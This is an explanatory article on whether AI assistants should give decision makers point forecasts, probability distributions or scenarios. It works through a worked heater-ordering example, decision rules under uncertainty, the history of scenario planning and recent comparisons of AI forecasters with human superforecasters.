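# Should AI assistants give decision makers point forecasts or structured scenarios?

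## What are point forecasts, probability distributions and scenarios?

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity. Governments, companies and households use forecasts to decide how much to build, buy, store or insure. Many now ask for forecasts from AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that people consult for advice. An assistant can answer in several formats. A point forecast is a single value, either the expected or the most likely outcome. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible outcome. A scenario coherently describes one way the future could unfold and what would cause it, usually without giving a probability.

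Point forecasts, probability distributions and scenarios can all be based on the same evidence, but they give the decision maker quite different information. A small purchasing problem shows the difference.

### The heater order

A retailer has to decide in autumn how many portable heaters to stock, and asks an AI assistant. Each heater costs $15 and sells for $100. The retailer orders once, and any heater left over after winter is worthless. Demand depends on the weather:

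| Winter | Probability | Heaters customers want |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 600 |
| Normal | 50% | 1,000 |
| Cold | 20% | 1,800 |

An unsold heater loses the retailer $15, while a customer who finds the shelf empty costs it $85 in missed profit, so the best order size depends on both amounts as well as the weather.

The figures are invented, but real seasonal odds look similar. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, publishes a three-month outlook that gives the chances of cold, near-average and mild weather. The normal chances are 20%, 60% and 20%, according to the Met Office's *Weather services for contingency planners*, and each new outlook shifts them. For October to December 2025, the forecasters gave cold weather 15%, near average 55% and mild 30%, as Stavrou reported in *Met Office gives first verdict on winter weather outlook* (2025). Another outlook showed an increased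 chance of cold, but the Met Office cautions in its *Winter outlook* that this does not guarantee a severe winter.

### Answering with one number

If the retailer wants a single figure, the assistant could reasonably give either the mean or the most likely value. The mean, which weights each demand level by its probability, is 0.3 × 600 + 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,800 = 1,040. The most likely value is 1,000, the demand in a normal winter.

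The figures 1,040 and 1,000 are close together, but they mean different things. The average over many such winters would be 1,040 customers, although no winter in the table has that number. A forecast of 1,000 would be exactly right half the time. A retailer who receives either figure without a label cannot tell which kind it is.

Both figures leave out the spread. Demand is 400 below the most likely value in a mild winter and 800 above it in a cold one. The assistant would also answer "1,040" if demand were certain to be 1,040, or if it were equally likely to be 540 or 1,540, even though the buyer's problem is very different in each of the three cases.

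### Answering with a distribution, or part of one

The full distribution is the table itself: a 30% chance of 600, a 50% chance of 1,000 and a 20% chance of 1,800. The retailer can use it to work out the mean, the most likely value and the expected profit from any order. But the table doesn't show why demand would be three times as high in a cold winter as in a mild one, or which early signs to watch for. It also has no row for a winter in which a rival chain goes bankrupt and its customers need another place to buy heaters.

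The retailer also cannot see how reliable the odds are. A 20% chance of a cold winter might come from forty years of records or from a guess. To address this, the Met Office advises planners to keep a "watching brief" on its three-month outlook and not to commit resources based on it. The outlook covers the average over the whole country, and the science does not yet allow it to include the number of frosty nights, which may matter more to someone selling heaters.

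Advisers often give only part of a distribution, such as a range with a stated probability. Hendry and Pretis note in *Analysing differences between scenarios* (2022) that economists regularly put such ranges around a projected path, as the Bank of England does in its "fan charts". For the heaters, the assistant could truthfully say that there is an 80% chance that demand will lie between 600 and 1,000, or that there is a 70% chance that it will lie between 1,000 and 1,800. Both statements follow from the same table, but they would push a hurried reader toward different orders.

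Another partial form is the probability of a single event, such as "a 20% chance that demand exceeds 1,000". The retailer does not learn how large the excess might be.

Some users prefer a simplified probability distribution. The National Academies' *Uncertainty in Decision Making* reports that customers of one private weather company wanted to know the worst case, the forecaster's best guess and how confident the forecaster was. Many preferred a split into low, medium and high likelihood over a continuous curve, with 80% in the middle band and 10% on either side. This is one company's account of its own clients, so it is only weak evidence of demand.

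A conditional forecast is a probability or value that applies if a stated condition is met, such as "if the winter is cold, customers will want 1,800 heaters". The table has three, one per row, each with the probability of its condition. Without that probability, readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a prediction that the condition will occur. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because a mild winter doesn't show how many heaters customers would have wanted in a cold one.

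Forecasts that depend on someone's choice raise another difficulty. Suppose the assistant forecasts sales of 1,000 at the current price and 1,300 if the retailer cuts the price to $80. Hendry and Pretis show that the difference between two such projections is accurate only if the relationships in the model stay the same after the change, a property they call invariance. In their simulated example, an agency shifts a policy variable and the private sector reacts in a way that cancels the projected effect. Similarly, a competitor could cancel the retailer's gain by matching the price cut. A forecast can also prompt a reaction. Hendry and Pretis cite the British projection of half a million COVID-19 deaths under the policy of the time, which led to a change of policy and much lower predictions.

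### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check an adviser's probabilities for calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An assistant that gives a 70% chance to each of ten events is well calibrated on those ten if seven happen, and overconfident if only four do.

Ten events are a weak test, since luck alone would often produce six or eight. A single winter is an even weaker one, because a freeze does not disprove a forecast that gave cold weather a 20% chance.

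The Brier score measures accuracy by taking the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome in each case, then averaging. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to one that does not, the squared differences are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.065.

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

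The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. The score meets this goal because a forecaster who believes that rain has probability p and writes down q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, writing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while writing 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

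Brier's example also shows why calibration is not enough. He used ten actual forecasts of rain, on occasions when rain fell three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in telling the wet occasions from the dry ones. On the modern scale of 0 to 1, the constant 30% scores 0.21 and the actual forecasts score 0.095. Brier's original scores are twice as large, at 0.42 and 0.19, because his formula adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

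### Answering with scenarios

The word "scenario" has been used more loosely. The American strategist Herman Kahn, who did most to popularise it, described scenarios as attempts to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) answered the complaint that they might be out of touch with reality by saying that nobody was using them to predict. He saw them as a way to widen the range of possibilities an analyst considers and to force attention onto details. He conceded that they may be little help with possibilities they leave out.

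Scholars have long complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions, counted how often words appeared in them, and found more agreement than the complaints suggested. The definitions generally describe a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces that shape it, belonging to a set whose members differ in some meaningful way. These definitions come mainly from one school of practice, which judges scenarios by their plausibility. Other schools do attach probabilities to scenarios, so leaving them out is a convention.

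For the heaters, the assistant might describe three winters:

- **Mild.** Westerly winds keep the cold away into February, heating bills stay low, and 600 people buy a heater, mostly to replace a broken one.
- **Normal.** Frost arrives in December, and 1,000 people buy.
- **Cold.** A long freeze begins before Christmas and gas prices jump. Families start heating one room instead of the whole house, and 1,800 people want a heater.

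The retailer now has causes to think about and signs to watch, such as gas prices, but no probabilities. A freeze with a 20% chance probably calls for a different order than one with a 2% chance. It is also impossible to compute a Brier score for a scenario without a probability.

A scenario set is several scenarios chosen to differ in ways that matter to the decision. It is easily confused with a point forecast that has an optimistic and a pessimistic variant, such as "base case 1,000, low case 600, high case 1,800", which only adds a margin on each side of one estimate. Pierre Wack, who directed the business environment division of Royal Dutch Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, criticized such variants in *Scenarios* (1985). He gave the example of planners who say that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel, which puts numbers on an obvious uncertainty without helping anyone decide.

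Wack had learned this from failure. An early exercise at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil rules, into four scenarios, which led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's first group-wide scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide span of futures, but top managers could not tell from them what to do. So the planners studied the people whose decisions determined the numbers. They worked out, for instance, that Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, which would give Iran a reason to raise prices instead of output. Some things that had looked uncertain were more or less settled already. Wack compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which is certain to reach the cities downstream within days.

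Another weakness of scenarios that vary along a single scale is that readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that when Shell's team produced sets of three, managers tended to choose the middle one as a best guess. From 1989, two scenarios became the norm at Shell. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) reports that Wack advised varying several critical uncertainties for this reason.

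The three heater winters only partly meet that standard. They have causes, but they simply range from warm to cold, and a retailer who picks the middle one returns to the single forecast of 1,000. A better set might include a mild winter in which electricity prices double and people stop using central heating, or a cold one in which a discount chain sells heaters at $40.

### Where scenario planning came from

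According to the magazine strategy+business, Kahn began telling short stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, while he was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US defence research organisation. The method developed in American military planning over the following decade. The name "scenario" came from the film business. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it, and Kahn liked that it emphasised making a story.

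Shell took up the idea in the late 1960s. In 1965 the company had introduced a computer system that planned its business six years ahead by assuming steady growth, which some of its planners doubted. In 1967 Wack and a colleague, Ted Newland, joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, Kahn's research centre, that imagined the world up to 2000. Shell finished its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971. One possibility its planners sketched in 1971 and 1972 was that oil-producing countries would take control of the market and cut output. In late 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

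That coincidence made the method famous. The *Harvard Business Review*, in its introduction to Wack's article, credited Shell's planners with preparing management for the crisis, though not for its timing. Andersson (2021) is more sceptical, and describes in *Ghost in a Shell* how Wack's followers turned the story into something of a myth. Shell's rival BP had also foreseen, in a study of its own, that producing countries might restrict supply.

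### What AI systems return today

An AI forecaster is an AI system with added tools and instructions for estimating the probability of future events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander tried one, built by the company FutureSearch, on a project that aims to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Forecasters need precise questions, so Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, rather than whether the project would succeed.

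The system split the research among several AI agents. In five minutes and for $8, it returned a probability of 7% with 212 sources. Its written reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, a tight development schedule, and the likelihood that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness.

A competing system, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%. A superforecaster, meaning a person with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. It is encouraging that the answers are close, but this is one question, and nobody can score the answers before 2040.

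General chat assistants have no fixed format, so their answers depend heavily on how the request is worded. A retailer who asks how many heaters to buy will often get a figure with some caveats. If the retailer asks for scenarios instead, the assistant may well give optimistic, base and pessimistic cases, the kind of set Wack warned against.

Before using an AI forecaster, the retailer would need to turn "how many heaters?" into a precise question, such as how likely demand is to exceed a given number. Much depends on how well the retailer does that. Under the odds in the table, demand has a 20% chance of exceeding 1,200 and the same chance of exceeding 1,700.

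## What does a decision maker need from a forecast?

The retailer has to place an order, so a forecast is useful only if it leads to a better order. Suppose the assistant answers with the mean demand, 1,040, and the retailer orders that many heaters for $15,600. In a mild winter the shop sells 600 of them at $100 each and makes a profit of $44,400. The profit is $84,400 in a normal winter and $88,400 in a cold one, when every heater sells. With chances of 30%, 50% and 20% for the three winters, the average profit is $73,200.

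An order of 1,800 heaters does better. It costs $27,000 and leaves a profit of $33,000, $73,000 or $153,000, depending on the winter, for an average of $77,000. A retailer who wants the highest average profit should order 1,800, even though at least 800 will go unsold in four winters out of five.

### The order-quantity rule

To see why, suppose the retailer is considering adding one more heater to its order. If demand exceeds the current order, the extra heater sells and adds $85 of profit. Otherwise it loses $15. If p is the chance that demand exceeds the current order, adding the heater raises expected profit when 85p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.15. So the retailer should keep adding heaters until the chance of selling another one drops to 15% or less. At that point the order has at least an 85% chance of covering demand.

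In general, when leftovers are worthless, the best order is the quantile of demand at (price − cost)/price. That fraction is the probability that demand will be no higher than the order. For the heaters, it is (100 − 15)/100 = 0.85. Textbooks call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Demand for heaters can be 600, 1,000 or 1,800, so no order covers it with a probability of exactly 85%. In such cases, the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* recommends ordering the smallest quantity whose cumulative probability reaches the required fraction. An order of 600 covers demand 30% of the time and an order of 1,000 covers it 80% of the time, so the best order is 1,800. In the page's smoother example, demand has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 100. The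 required fraction is about 0.88 and the best order is 469, a third above the mean.

### The cost–loss rule

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to grit the roads, evacuate a town or buy insurance. In each case, someone can pay a cost C now to avoid a loss L if a bad event happens. Paying is worthwhile on average when the probability of the event times L is greater than C, or equivalently when the probability exceeds C/L.

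The heater order fits this form too. Suppose the retailer will order at least 1,000 and is considering another 800. They cost $12,000, and without them the shop would miss $80,000 of sales in a cold winter. The threshold is 12,000/80,000, or 15%, the same as before. At a 20% chance of a cold winter, the extra heaters bring in $16,000 on average, which is $4,000 more than they cost. That $4,000 is the difference between the $77,000 from ordering 1,800 and the $73,000 from ordering 1,000.

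For this choice, the retailer needs to know only whether the chance of a cold winter is above or below 15%. The better order is the same at 20% as at 40%, but it changes between 14% and 16%. The Met Office's outlook for October to December 2025 put the chance of cold weather at exactly 15%, where the two orders earn the same on average.

### When one number is enough

A point forecast is enough when errors in either direction cost the same, provided the assistant gives the median. If the heaters sold for $30, a missing heater and a leftover one would each cost the retailer $15. The required fraction would be 0.5, and the best order would be the median, 1,000. Ordering the mean of 1,040 would add 40 heaters that sell only in a cold winter, and the retailer would lose an average of $360 on those 40. The mean is the right number when the loss grows with the square of the error.

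One rough number is also enough when no plausible outcome would change the decision. For example, if the retailer is only deciding whether to stock heaters at all, the answer is yes in all three winters.

Otherwise a point forecast can mislead badly. Mean demand is 1,040 whether demand is certain to be 1,040, is equally likely to be 540 or 1,540, or follows the table of winters. But at the retailer's costs, the best orders are 1,040, 1,540 and 1,800 respectively, so no standard safety margin would work for all three.

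An assistant that knew the retailer's costs could work all this out and answer "1,800", which is a single number and the right one. But that is a recommendation for one shop. Other shops that face the same winters would need other orders:

| Cost per heater | Price | Required fraction | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $100 | 0.85 | 1,800 |
| $40 | $60 | 0.33 | 1,000 |
| $45 | $60 | 0.25 | 600 |

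If the assistant sends all three shops the same number and they order it, at least two will order the wrong amount. Each shop can work out its own order if the assistant sends the probabilities instead.

### Why a calibrated distribution is never worse

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, consider a forecaster who advises many farmers and does not know their individual circumstances. They prove that calibrated probabilities leave every user at least as well off, on average, as a single-outcome message made from those probabilities.

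The proof starts with a user who has the full distribution and picks the action with the highest expected payoff under it. Any action that a user with only the point forecast might pick is also open to the first user, so for any given forecast the first user's expected payoff is at least as high. Because the probabilities are calibrated, these expected payoffs match what users will get on average, so the user with the distribution also does at least as well on average over all forecasts. This result is one direction of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

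A decision maker who is "at least as well off" with the distribution may gain nothing from it, like the shop that only wants to know whether to stock heaters. The guarantee also has conditions, which an AI assistant can easily fail to meet.

A decision maker most needs the forecast to be calibrated. If the true chance of a cold winter is 5% and the assistant says 20%, the retailer orders 1,800 and earns $8,000 less on average than if it had followed a bare point forecast of 1,000.

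The comparison is also only with a point forecast drawn from the same distribution. A distribution from a poorly informed source can be worth less than a single number from a well-informed one. If an adviser correctly predicted the coming winter every autumn, the retailer would earn $88,400 a year on average, $11,400 more than with the best order under the odds.

Users also have to understand the probabilities, and Aitken and colleagues note that comprehension varies with phrasing and context. The proof also does not guarantee that the forecast is better than no forecast. Suppose the retailer knows that the rival shop across the road has just closed, but the assistant lacks this information. If the retailer relies only on the assistant's odds, the order may be worse than it would have been without the forecast.

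People with the same costs may differ in how much risk they can bear. A farmer whose livelihood depends on one crop may refuse to plant at a 30% chance that the first rains will fail, while a neighbour with a salary may go ahead. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a good year and nothing in a drought, and the chance of drought is 10%. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16. The example represents the farmer's aversion to risk by valuing each income at its square root. Without a forecast, buying insurance is worth 8.5 on average and going without is worth 9, so the farmer doesn't buy.

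Now suppose a forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and puts the chance at one half in the other 20%. The farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. The farmer is better off because the average value of the income to the farmer rises from 9 to 9.3, even though average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7.

The retailer's order depends on the same thing. A retailer with no other income and the same square-root attitude to money would value an order of 1,000 almost exactly as much as one of 1,800.

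### Taking the probabilities away

Suppose the assistant describes the mild, normal and cold winters but gives no odds. The retailer can still work out the profit from each order in each winter:

| Order | Mild | Normal | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 1,000 | $45,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| 1,800 | $33,000 | $73,000 | $153,000 |

No order is best in every winter, so the retailer needs a rule for choosing. A cautious rule is to pick the order with the highest worst-case profit. The lowest profits are $51,000, $45,000 and $33,000, so this rule picks 600. The choice depends only on profits in the mild winter, so the $102,000 that a cold one could add doesn't affect it.

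Another rule uses regret, which is the gap between what a choice earned and what the best choice for that winter would have earned:

| Order | Mild | Normal | Cold | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $0 | $34,000 | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| 1,800 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $18,000 |

Minimizing the maximum regret means ordering 1,800, or 1,620 if the retailer can order any quantity. But no set of odds on these three winters would make 1,620 a better order than both 1,000 and 1,800.

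*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a different standard, called robust satisficing. The decision maker decides what outcome is good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If the shop has to clear $40,000 to pay its rent, it can do so in every winter by ordering 600 or 1,000, but ordering 1,800 would leave it short in a mild one. The retailer would probably order 1,000, because that earns far more than 600 in a normal or cold winter.

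So the same three scenarios support orders of 600, 1,000 and 1,800, depending on the rule, and nothing in them favours one rule over another. The retailer can work out from the profit table that ordering 1,800 earns more on average than ordering 1,000 only if a cold winter has more than a 15% chance, since the larger order earns $68,000 more in a cold winter and $12,000 less in either of the other two. But without odds the retailer cannot tell whether the real chance is above or below 15%. If it were 2%, ordering 1,800 would earn $10,400 less on average than ordering 1,000. The regret table would not change, so choosing by regret would still lead to an order of 1,800.

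The regret rule also depends on which scenarios the assistant includes. Suppose it adds a winter in which a rival chain goes bankrupt and 3,000 people come looking for heaters. The largest regret would then be $102,000 from ordering 1,800 and $36,000 from ordering 3,000, so the rule would favor ordering 3,000 however unlikely the bankruptcy is. The order-quantity rule would leave the order at 1,800 if the assistant gave the bankruptcy a 1% chance.

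### The case for scenarios when nobody knows the odds

The retailer has odds because weather services have records of many past winters. Many decisions have no such record. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, or the values to use in ranking the results.

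They were writing during a dispute about climate policy. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions over the 21st century. It assigned no probabilities to them and said that none was the most likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that the world first had to assess how likely warming was.

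The IPCC (2007) later described both positions. One is that if experts decline to give probabilities, decision makers will inevitably supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control known biases. The other is that when the models are in dispute, probabilities drawn from experts may misrepresent the uncertainty.

Lempert and colleagues took the second side. They worried that officials would believe whichever expert probabilities suited their existing priorities, and that people tend to read any published distribution as a true measure of likelihood. The usual method, which they called "predict-then-act", is to estimate the probabilities and then rank the options by expected value. They suggested instead starting with the options and asking in which futures each one does badly.

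Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts begin with a plan, often the current one. They run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. Those conditions become the scenarios. The planners then look for changes that would improve the plan in those conditions, and test the revised plan in the same way.

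*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it left out climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them the total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: rainfall down by 10% or more, a drop of at least 3% in the rain that soaks into the aquifers, and larger than expected climate effects on imported water.

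This gave the agency something precise to plan for. Reviewing the plan every five years, and acting if the gap between supply and demand grew too wide, cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency chose that approach with some extra early work on recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. These are RAND's own counts of modelled cases. The 120 cases out of 200 do not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had established how likely each case was.

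A scenario in this method describes where a plan fails, so an assistant could produce them for almost any plan a user brings. They would be more useful to the retailer than three winters ranging from warm to cold. If the retailer plans to order 1,000 heaters, the assistant can point out that the order fails only in a cold winter, when the retailer would miss 800 sales.

That may suggest a better option. Suppose the supplier will reserve 800 heaters for a fee of $3 each, and the retailer can buy them at the usual $15 once a freeze sets in. Ordering 1,000 and reserving 800 earns $42,600 in a mild winter, $82,600 in a normal one and $150,600 in a cold one. The largest regret falls to $8,400. Under the original odds, the average profit is $84,200, $7,200 more than the best of the three plain orders.

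Lempert and colleagues think predict-then-act is probably a better choice than their method when science can define the boundaries of a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. A seasonal heater order with no reservations is one such problem. They also accept that analysts using their method make subjective choices about which models, ranges and strategies to include.

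Guarding against errors in a forecast can also make decisions worse. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares decision rules that rely on estimated probabilities with rules that guard against errors in them. The guarded rules improved the worst outcomes, but in some regions relying on the estimates worked better. Worst-case performance was best at 0.36 on a scale of caution from 0 to 1, so the most cautious rule was not the best even for avoiding bad outcomes.

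### Does every choice imply a probability anyway?

The retailer can decline to state a probability but still has to order something. For a retailer who wants the highest average profit, ordering 1,000 instead of 1,800 makes sense only if the chance of a cold winter is 15% or less. A Bayesian, who holds that a rational person can assign a probability to any uncertain event, would conclude that the retailer has implicitly used a probability and that it would be better to state and check it.

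The philosopher John Broome grants that the evidence does not settle the probabilities relevant to climate policy, but his advice is still to "stick with expected value theory" and do one's best with them (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022, *Tough enough?*).

Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a problem with the idea of robustness. A robust option does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, and judging how wide a range is requires some way of measuring how many futures it contains. A rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, a forerunner of robust decision making, makes this measurement explicit. It gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and picks the option that comes out best under the largest share of them.

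For the heaters, 1,800 is the best of the three plain orders under about 72% of the possible assignments of probabilities to the winters, 1,000 under 26% and 600 under 2%. If every assignment counts equally, their average gives each winter a one-third chance, so this method still relies on a probability forecast. The statistician Leonard Savage made the general point that someone who has probabilities over probabilities can always average them into a single one.

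One answer is that a choice reflects aims as well as beliefs. A shop that has to clear $40,000 for its rent may order 1,000 heaters even if it accepts a 20% chance of a cold winter, because ordering 1,800 would leave it short of the rent in a mild one. So the order doesn't show that the retailer thinks cold weather is unlikely. A Bayesian can reply that the calculation should include a heavy penalty for missing the rent, and no heater order could settle which description is right.

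Another answer is that the evidence may support only a range. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the view that when evidence is incomplete, the right response is an equally incomplete opinion, such as "between 5% and 25%". On this view the range contains no true figure for the retailer to find, so there is nothing to average. They are not sure that this is enough to defend robust decision making, because its advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The defence is also weaker when analysts count futures instead of probability assignments, since exactly one future will come true.

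A range of probabilities can still guide a decision. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) describes a method that repeats the standard Bayesian calculation for every set of probabilities and values the analyst considers reasonable. Suppose the retailer accepts that the chance of a cold winter is between 5% and 25%, and the chance of a mild winter stays at 30%. Ordering 1,800 earns $8,000 less on average than ordering 1,000 if the chance of cold is 5%, and $8,000 more if it is 25%, so the better order depends on where in the range the true chance lies. Reserving 800 heaters beats both orders across the whole range, because it beats ordering 1,000 whenever the chance of cold is above about 3.5% and beats ordering 1,800 whenever that chance is below 80%.

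The retailer no longer has to argue about whether the chance of cold is 14% or 16%. It still needs a rough probability, because at 2% the reservation fee would be more than the expected gain from the reservation.

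## How good are the forecasts and scenarios that AI systems produce?

The order-quantity rule leads to the right order only if events given a 20% chance, such as a cold winter, happen about 20% of the time. Researchers can check this for AI forecasters by collecting their forecasts, waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts. By mid-2026 the best systems scored about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on questions that are easy to collect and score.

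### How ForecastBench works

An AI model may have been trained on the answer to a question about the past, so a fair test needs questions that nobody can answer yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench*, a test that keeps adding such questions (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, which the institute takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, four platforms that publish crowd forecasts. One asked whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling templates with public data such as share prices and economic statistics. According to the research group Epoch AI, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night.

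Teams that enter the main leaderboard may give their systems search tools, extra training or several models that work together. On market questions, the systems also see the market's probability, or price, from ten days before the deadline, as the human forecasters did.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), whose pseudonymous author recomputed the scores from the institute's public data and code, explains the adjustment for market questions. The institute takes a forecaster's squared error on each question, subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, and averages the differences, so a negative score means that the forecaster was more accurate than the market.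 On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

The market is therefore the common benchmark for comparing 2024 with 2026, and the comparison is fair as long as the market was about equally hard to beat in both years.

### What a score of 69 means

The institute publishes its results on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being completely certain and wrong every time scores 0. The earlier pair of forecasts with a Brier score of 0.065 has an index of 74.5.

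Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in October 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

Harford illustrates these scores, which are not percentages of correct answers, with an imaginary forecaster who would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that does not. This forecaster always leans the right way but is never very sure. Real forecasters are sometimes confident and wrong. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 11% or 89% would get roughly the same score, and the outcome they thought unlikely would still happen about one time in nine. For a similar forecaster with the ordinary person's score of 62.8, it would happen about one time in six.

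The average also combines questions that vary widely in how uncertain they are. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the market had nearly settled them already. A cold winter with a 20% probability is much less settled. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.16 on that question, or an index of 60. The retailer shouldn't expect 69 on a seasonal weather question just because a system averages 69 overall.

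On a single question, the index rewards exaggeration because it amounts to the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 by saying so and 70 by claiming to be certain. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index rewards honest probabilities just as the Brier score does. After a reader pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded it and published an explanation of why the leaderboard's rankings do not change.

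### The July 2026 result

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had likely caught up. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and discards what is stale or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning before producing the final number.

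If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These gaps are too small to rule out equal accuracy, but that doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

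In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. These suit machines because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. In July, Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often concern one-off events with no long record behind them.

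Progress has been fast. In 2024, *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) described language models as approaching human forecasters but not yet surpassing them.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Since 2024, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared AI forecasters with people by giving both the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI forecasters answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the platform, answered 99 of those. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The AI forecasters could not see the professionals' forecasts or discussion.

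Metaculus selects the ten AI forecasters that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection. It then combines each group's forecasts into one, using the median for yes/no questions. It scores those questions by dividing the AI team's probability for the actual outcome by the professionals' and multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

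The table shows the averages. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows what each score would mean in a single case where the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% chance.

| Tournament | AI team's average score | Equivalent AI probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
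| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer tournament (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in more than 90% of samples. The professionals had won clearly in three of the first four tournaments.

The AI team needed good members as well as many of them. A team of all 274 AI forecasters in the summer tournament scored −12.08. The best individual professionals still did better than the best individual AI forecasters, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

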